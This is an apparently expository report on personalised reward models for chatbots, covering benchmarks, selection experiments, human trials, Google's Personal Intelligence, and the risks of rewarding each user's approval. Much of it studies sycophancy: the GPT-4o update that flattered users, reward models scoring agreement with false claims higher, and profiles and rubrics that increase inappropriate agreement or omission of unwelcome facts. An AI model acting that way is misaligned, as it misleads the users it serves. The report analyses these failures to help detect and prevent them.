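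| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 71% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-8B | 69% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-1B | 67% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-3B | 67% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 66% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

InternLM2-7B came first on every measure. But InternLM2-1.8B, which was barely better than chance on the benchmark, came second in both tests of the answers. This may be because the benchmark's pairs came from a much stronger model than Qwen 2.5 0.5B. A reward model could be good at rejecting a small model's muddled answers without detecting which subjects a fluent answer leaves out.

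Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. For each model, you subtract one rank from the other and square the result. For the benchmark and best-of-16, the squares are 0, 9, 0, 0, 1 and 16 in the order of the table, which add up to 26. With six models, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 26}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} = 0.26$$

For reinforcement learning, the correlation is 0.37. Two random rankings of six models have a correlation of at least 0.26 about 33% of the time and at least 0.37 about 25% of the time, so these results are weak evidence that the benchmark predicts anything.

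A single model can also change the result substantially. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Skywork-8B and InternLM2-7B are only about 2 points apart on the benchmark, and if Skywork-8B had come just ahead, the best-of-16 correlation would be 0.03. The six models also come from just two families, so they are not independent tests.

Ma, Gao and colleagues cite the narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy as evidence that the rankings are robust. Each accuracy is fairly precise because it is measured on about 1,000 pairs, but the intervals can't show whether a seventh reward model would follow the same pattern.

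The researchers also emphasise NDCG, which gives extra weight to the top of a ranking. Their benchmark scores 0.92 out of 1 for best-of-16, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for the Chatbot Arena and PRISM parts of PersonalRewardBench. But with their formula, putting the right model first is enough to score 0.67, so the 0.92 depends largely on InternLM2-7B coming first in both rankings.

Even a strong correlation would not show that personalisation improves answers, because the experiment doesn't compare a personalised reward model with a pooled one. All six reward models are general-purpose, and they scored the benchmark's pairs without any information about the person asking. The experiment tests whether the benchmark can identify good general reward models.

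The reinforcement learning results show that a reward model can do harm. Four of the six trained policy models scored lower than the untrained one in at least one of the three subject categories. With Skywork-8B, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on society and culture. The researchers had switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which probably made such failures more likely.

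### Choosing among 64 answers

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured how much people could gain from better selection alone. They had Qwen 2.5 7B write 64 answers to each prompt, which already included information about the user, and found the answer with the highest ROUGE-L score against a reference text for that user. The difference between this score and the score of a single random sample is the most that best-of-64 could gain.

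The best of four ordinary reward models captured 23% of the possible gain on one dataset and less than 12% on the other eight. When the policy model wrote long answers to questions, none of the four did better than picking at random. Some got worse as the number of answers to choose from grew. On paper titles, the ROUGE-L score of the answers chosen by InternLM2's reward model fell by 3.8 points as the number of answers rose from one to 64, which is what you would expect if the model sometimes gave poor answers very high scores.

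These figures reflect answer quality only if answers more similar to the reference are better for the user. BLEU and ROUGE-L both measure shared wording, but they ranked the same answer first out of 64 in only 12% to 37% of cases. For the three question-answering datasets, the references are the preferred answers from Personalized RewardBench, written by a language model. The paper describes all its references as the users' own writing, which can't be right for these three datasets.

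Ma, Zhang and Zhao then trained a small network to predict ROUGE-L from the policy model's own embeddings of the question, the user's profile and the answer. They trained it on batches of answers written by the same policy model, to match the choices it would be used for. It selected better answers than the ordinary reward models on all nine datasets. An ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters did even better after the researchers fine-tuned it on the same kind of data, capturing 22% to 70% of the possible gain. A reward model can therefore improve selection considerably if it is trained on choices like those it will be used to make.

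The researchers compared their network with personalised reward models on three datasets in which a model explains why a product or place suits a particular user. The table gives the ROUGE-L score of the chosen answer, out of 100.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 26.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| VPL | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Small network, no preference labels from the user | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
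| PAL | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| Reward factorisation | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| SynthesizeMe | 19.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

The small network did about as well as VPL, even though it used no preference labels from the user. SynthesizeMe captured only 1% to 2% of the possible gain, so its choices were close to random. Removing the persona from its prompt made little difference.

The comparison is rather unfair to SynthesizeMe. No one had labelled these answers, so the researchers treated the answer with the higher ROUGE-L score as the one the user preferred. They trained every other method in the table to predict ROUGE-L or labels derived from it. SynthesizeMe used those labels to write a persona, but its judge was a Llama 8B model that had not been fine-tuned and was asked to choose what the user would like. The result shows that SynthesizeMe was bad at picking the answer closest to a reference, but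 users might have been happier with its choices than the scores suggest.

The researchers also replaced each user's fitted parameters or past examples with another user's. For every trained method, including their own, this changed the average score by no more than 0.08 points out of 100. GPO and VPL had learned to select answers that resembled the references, but they hardly used the individual's data. Ma, Zhang and Zhao think this is because the profile was already in the prompt when the policy model wrote the answers, so all 64 were personalised before selection began. If they are right, a personalised reward model has less to add when the chatbot already has good information about the user. Their explanation would also be consistent with the success of retrieved examples on Pref-LaMP.

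### When people judge the answers

ROUGE doesn't measure whether a person would be happier with an answer, but we can ask the person. Singh and colleagues did this for FSPO, which puts a person's past choices in the prompt of a model trained to learn from them. They recruited 50 people through the website Prolific, evenly split across genders and continents. Each person labelled some pairs of answers, then saw 11 new questions, each with two answers in random order. One answer came from FSPO, using that person's labels, and the other came from a model that had no information about them.

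Participants preferred FSPO's answers to those of the original Llama 3.2 3B model 68.2% of the time, and to those of a version the researchers had fine-tuned on varied answers 72.3% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 70% is roughly the average of these two results. Its higher figure of 87% comes from GPT-4o judging on behalf of simulated users.

The preference for FSPO is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers' statistical test assumed that every judgement was independent, even though each participant made several. It is less clear how much of the preference came from personalisation, because the researchers also gave FSPO, but neither comparison model, extra preference training, which can improve answers for everyone.

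In tests with simulated users, FSPO won 82.6% of the time against the original Llama model. A model with the same kind of preference training, but apparently without the user's past choices, won 72.4%. About two-thirds of FSPO's advantage over 50% could have come from general preference training. The past choices did seem to help, since FSPO's win rate rose from 65.7% with one example to 82.6% with eight. But the human trial didn't include a model with the extra preference training and no past choices, so we don't know how much the choices helped real people.

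The questions were also fairly easy to personalise. Singh and colleagues deliberately avoided values and politics and concentrated on topics such as travel, where a recommendation can suit one person better than another without much risk. FSPO generated its answers directly, so the trial didn't test whether a reward model could choose well from several candidate answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested reward factorisation with a much stronger policy model, GPT-4o. They estimated real users' weights from their choices, then used the resulting reward to steer its answers. People preferred these to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This is encouraging because GPT-4o's defaults are harder to beat than those of a model with 3 billion parameters. But steering with a good pooled reward model might also beat the defaults, so the personal weights may not account for all of the improvement.

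PLUS, which writes a summary of each user, has a similar win rate. With the summary in the prompt, GPT-4o's answers won 72% of comparisons with standard GPT-4o, according to the abstract. The abstract doesn't specify whether people or a model judged the answers, so this figure shouldn't be treated as a third human trial. The comparison also tested the summary only as a chatbot profile and didn't use the reward model to choose or train anything.

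A direct test would score one batch of answers to Ruth's question with both a pooled reward model and her personalised one. Ruth would then see the answer each model scored highest and say which she preferred, without knowing which model it came from. The researchers could also show her the answer Karl's reward model scored highest. If she liked it as much as the one her own model scored highest, any improvement over the pooled model's answer would not be personal to her.

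## Evidence from products in use, and the risks of rewarding what each user likes

On 14 January 2026, Google launched a test version of Personal Intelligence for paying subscribers in the United States. Users who turn it on can connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search to Google's Gemini chatbot, which then uses data from those services to shape its answers.

### Google's Personal Intelligence

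Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, describes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* how he asked Gemini for his minivan's tyre size while queuing at a tyre shop. Gemini gave the size and suggested one option for daily driving and another for all weathers, referring to family road trips it had found in his photos. The size is the same for anyone with that van, but the advice depended on how his family uses it.

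Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that Gemini 3 can read a million tokens at once, but that a user's emails and photos often exceed this many times over. Google's software therefore searches the connected apps for items relevant to the request and puts a selection in the prompt, which the company calls context packing.

On 23 November 2026, Google added Google Wallet to the sources that AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, can use. *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) said Drive and the Gemini app would follow. *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Wallet lets AI Mode read about a user's spending and suggest, for example, how to earn more credit-card points. AI Mode can't move the money, according to *Google AI Mode Can Now Use Drive And Wallet* (ETV Bharat,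 2026).

Personal Intelligence can therefore draw on searches, viewing, spending and past chats together. But Venkatachary describes only retrieval and context packing, and doesn't mention a reward model that scores answers for a particular person. Neither Woodward nor Venkatachary gives figures comparing answers with and without personalisation. The product is good evidence that users' histories shape answers in a deployed system, but not that a personalised reward model is involved or that such a model would judge answers more accurately than a pooled one.

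Google's two accounts of its training data differ slightly. Woodward and Venkatachary both write that Gemini doesn't train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. Woodward writes that Google trains on limited information, such as prompts and responses, after filtering or obscuring personal data. Venkatachary also lists "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped to answer the prompts. An excerpt from an email, or an inference such as "likes golf", could therefore reach the training data even though the inbox as a whole does not.

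That inference may be wrong. Woodward imagines a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he is only there because he loves his son. Google calls errors like this over-personalisation. Venkatachary gives other examples, such as a trip to Australia planned around coffee shops because the user likes them, or concert suggestions based on heavy-metal tickets bought for a brother. Gemini may also recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day. These are illustrations, and Google doesn't publish how often such errors occur.

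If a personalised reward model had learned that the father loves golf, it would reinforce the mistake by scoring answers about golf higher. Woodward asks users to give over-personalised answers a thumbs-down, but a thumbs-down, like a choice between two answers, doesn't record the reason. Users can also correct Gemini in words ("I don't like golf"), which is much more informative. But Venkatachary admits that Gemini sometimes misses corrections, and may suggest a steakhouse a week after a user has said they don't usually eat steak.

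### Field experiments with rewards shared by all users

Some developers have tested rewards based on user behaviour by randomly assigning real users to different versions of a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will leave a Love reaction on a message. The paper compares a baseline chatbot with two versions trained to get more Love reactions, one with moderate weight on this goal and one with more.

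Giving the reward model more weight brought more Love reactions and, most visibly, a more positive, "bubbly" tone. The version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people react warmly to a friendly goodbye. So the reward model did predict what users would like in practice, but optimising for it also produced behaviour no one had asked for.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test on RedNote, a Chinese social platform. The researchers trained a model to write search answers, using a reward that scores several qualities of an answer. Users engaged more with its answers than with the existing model's, and the researchers take this as a sign that people found the new answers helpful and were willing to read them. But engagement is only indirect evidence, since people may also spend longer on an answer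 because it is confusing or flatters them.

Both experiments show that training on a reward can change how people respond to a working product. But each tested a reward shared by all users, so they can't show whether Ruth would be better off with a reward fitted to her.

### What went wrong with GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

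OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

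Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to release the update. The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' approval, so a model that wins approval by flattery should do well in the trial.

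This signal was pooled, so the episode does not test personalised rewards, but the same basic problem applies to them. A developer who adds a person's approval to a main reward has to decide how much to weight it, and if the weight is high enough, approval can override accuracy.

Suppose Karl says his car goes 500 kilometres on a charge, when the test figure is 400. One answer corrects him and another agrees. The main reward favours the correction by 1 point. Karl's past feedback favours agreement by 3 points, while Ruth's favours correction by 1. If the pooled feedback is their average, it favours agreement by 1 point. The developer multiplies the feedback by a weight and adds it to the main reward. The table shows the correction's resulting lead over agreement, where a negative number means the false answer scores higher.

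| Feedback used | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both people's | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Karl's own | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Ruth's own | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With the lower weight, a pooled reward keeps the chatbot from agreeing with Karl's false claims, even though he likes agreement, while a personalised reward lets it agree with them. With the higher weight, a pooled reward makes the chatbot agree with false claims from both Ruth and Karl, and a personalised reward stops it from agreeing with Ruth's. A personalised reward can therefore reduce sycophancy for some people and increase it for others.

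Rewarding what each user likes may make answers worse for the people who most need correcting. In preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for answers that validated the user in conversations where the user showed little openness to disagreement. A reward model fitted to such a user would learn this preference without other people's labels to weaken it.

Sycophancy could also be harder to notice with personalised rewards. OpenAI's expert testers could try the one model that everyone would use. With a million personal rewards, testers can try only a sample, and a rise in average approval could hide serious sycophancy towards a minority.

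A scoring rubric can also make a model sycophantic, without any feedback from users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. In one, Claude instructed the judge to favour answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. The researchers picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy and trained Llama 3.2 3B twice for each value, once with a rubric that emphasised it and once with a rubric that emphasised its opposite.

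After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the second kind and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The effect is modest, and values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. But all 20 selected values showed the same pattern, and the gap grew throughout training. A personal rubric that rewards "supportive" answers for Karl could have the same effect if the judge scores agreement as support.

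### Whether profiles make chatbots agree with mistakes

Experiments on chatbots that read a user's profile suggest what to check for in personalised reward models, many of which read the same kind of profile.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested five models using real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot everyday questions, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had written from those conversations.

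| Model | Sycophantic answers, no history | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The researchers suspect that the large increases in sycophancy with memory profiles came more from the instruction to personalise the answer, which accompanied each profile, than from the student's history. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample. The study covers only ten conflicts, but the differences between models are large enough to show that a profile doesn't always increase sycophancy.

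Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with synthetic users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular persona. Adding that persona's profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a different persona's profile made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone did not explain the increase.

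The position of the profile also mattered. Agreement was 7 points higher than with no added context when the profile came immediately before the message, but only 2.4 points higher when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding came between them. That conversation alone slightly reduced agreement. Conversations with a persona, even a different one, increased it by about 2 points.

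Whether personalisation makes a model more compliant can depend on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* tested nine models with randomly generated personas. When people asked for personal advice, models with a persona gave more emotional validation but were also more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem. In debates, a persona made models more open to the user's position. In another of the paper's tests, one model defended a position against a second model for ten rounds. It gave up the position significantly more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experience than when its opponent used generic arguments.

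This study also used conflicts from the Reddit forum, but found that personas didn't affect whether models accepted the user's framing or held the user responsible. The Gemini and Claude results in the table seem to contradict this. One likely reason is that these researchers didn't tell the models how to use the persona. Another is that a random persona contains less information about the person than two weeks of conversations. A developer should therefore test the exact profile and instructions a product will use, because small changes to either may matter.

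In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a profile, memories of past conversations, both or neither. Over 3,000 cases, they report an average degradation of 61.7% on sycophancy and 45.9% on irrelevant personal references. The memories included "bait" conversations, which were related to the question but didn't help answer it. The percentages therefore measure how models perform when given bait, not how often a typical user would meet these problems.

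A chatbot with a memory can also agree with a user about events that never happened. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests this with plausible but false versions of a user's stored memories. If Karl says the chatbot recommended his car in an earlier chat, but that chat never took place, the chatbot shouldn't go along with him.

Developers could adapt these tests for reward models. They would collect pairs of answers in which one corrects a user's mistake and the other repeats it, then score both with and without the user's profile. If the reward model scores the false answer higher more often with the profile, personalisation has made it less accurate on these pairs, even if its average pairwise accuracy has gone up.

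### Which requirements a person's preferences may change

A model can use Ruth's preferences to choose between prose and bullets, but it shouldn't let Karl's change what it tells him about how far his car can go. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment* distinguishes affective alignment, which concerns tone, empathy and rapport, from epistemic alignment, which concerns what the model accepts as true and how firmly it holds a position. The paper argues that ideally only the first would change with the user.

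This rule is clear, but it doesn't cover which facts an answer should include. Ruth may reasonably want more about mining and less about acceleration. But an answer can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. If Karl likes good news about his car, a reward model could learn to give higher scores to answers that leave out how much range the car loses in cold weather.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure omissions of this kind. They combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests for advice and collected the options that models suggested to any persona, about 20 per request. They marked which options would be useful to each persona, then sampled each personalised answer 20 times to see which useful options were consistently missing. They also checked whether the missing options depended on attributes such as gender, age or economic status. They report an average degradation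 of 41.7% across the models on this kind of narrowing. Personalisation is meant to narrow the options somewhat, so losing useful options matters more than the total number.

One way to protect facts and safety is to check answers against fixed standards before considering anybody's taste. If P(x) is the set of answers to question x that pass the checks, the system returns

$$A^* = \underset{A \in P(x)}{\arg\max}\; r(x, A, u)$$

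The preferences of the person, u, affect the choice among acceptable answers but not which answers are acceptable. The checks may still use facts about the person that can make an answer dangerous, such as a nut allergy. In the example with Karl's car, the false answer would fail the check on facts and could not win however much approval it got, whereas with a weighted sum, enough approval could always make it win.

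The checks can make mistakes, and many questions have no agreed answer to check against. A false range figure would be easy to reject, but it would be harder to decide whether an answer about a family quarrel sides too readily with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers could also leave out the profile when a task calls for correction. That should help, but the system would have to recognise such a task first.

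### Who decides

What users like when they read an answer may conflict with what they want in the long run. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment* includes a benchmark of 250 such conflicts. In one, a user wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts to building up gradually. A reward model trained on this user's choices between answers would probably learn to favour the extreme workouts. Users are the obvious people to decide how much an answer should change, because they have to live with the result. Asking about their goals as well as their preferences would give them a say in how to resolve such conflicts.

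Developers can also overrule users' feedback. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that it was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly. This is a good argument for fixed standards, but overruling users gives companies considerable power over what people read, and their interests may differ from the user's. The Decoder's *Google taps its massive data advantage with new Gemini feature* points out that personal assistants also make more personalised advertising possible. A reward model trained on purchases could learn to favour answers that lead people to buy things.

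Publishing the standards would let outsiders check for this by comparing the stated limits with how the reward model scores answers for different people. A statement that "facts don't depend on the user" is easy to test with pairs like the ones about Karl's car, but one that the chatbot "respects the user's values" is too vague to test this way.

### Inferred traits, consent and correction

Ruth might connect her email so that Gemini can find her flights, without expecting it to infer her politics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* shows that a model may be able to infer a user's political views from ordinary chats. When the researchers asked models to guess students' views, the students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. These figures could be too high, because some students may have accepted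 descriptions vague enough to fit many people.

The guesses also affected the answers. Students rated how closely explanations of ten US political topics matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. The explanations moved about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to a student's views when the model had inferred the student's politics correctly, but not otherwise. A correct inference can therefore both reduce someone's privacy and lead the model to give them a more one-sided account.

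Google leaves app connections off by default, and users choose which to turn on. They can also regenerate an answer without personalisation or use a temporary chat. According to Woodward, Gemini is meant to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. These controls are sensible, but knowing which apps are connected doesn't let users predict what a model will infer from them. The records may also include people who never agreed to take part, such as the brother who received the concert tickets and the son on the golf course.

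A readable profile would let users see some of these inferences. Google plans to add a "Personalization" icon to AI Mode that shows what context shaped an answer, according to ETV Bharat. If Ruth sees that the chatbot used her receipt for a charging cable, she can explain that the cable was a present. But the icon wouldn't show how a reward model ranked the candidate answers, or what it stored about her in a vector.

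Deleting a record also may not undo what a model has learned from it. If a reward model was trained on labels based on a wrong assumption, the developer may have to correct the labels and retrain it. Consent to use a person's history for one answer should therefore be separate from consent to train a reward model on it, because the first is much easier to withdraw.

### People with little history

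Personalisation may serve some people worse, such as new users or those who refuse to share their data, because the system has less information about them. Even willing users can differ widely in how much history they have, as the Bespoke participants did. A system that needs a long history would favour heavy users and put pressure on people to give up privacy in return for better answers. A long history doesn't guarantee good service either. Venkatachary warns that on a shared YouTube account, Gemini may mistake one family member's interests for another's.

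Developers can use a pooled reward model until they have enough reliable information about a user, and the chatbot can ask for a missing detail when it matters. If Ruth asks about electric cars, the chatbot can ask whether she already owns one. Asking works on her first day and doesn't require access to her receipts. Developers should also report accuracy separately for users with short and long histories, because the average could rise even if new users gained nothing.

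People without a profile may also have an advantage. For most of the models in these experiments, adding a profile made inappropriate agreement more likely, so a new user may get an answer that suits her less well but is more likely to correct her mistakes. Comparisons between users with short and long histories should therefore measure factual errors and sycophancy as well as how much people like the answers.
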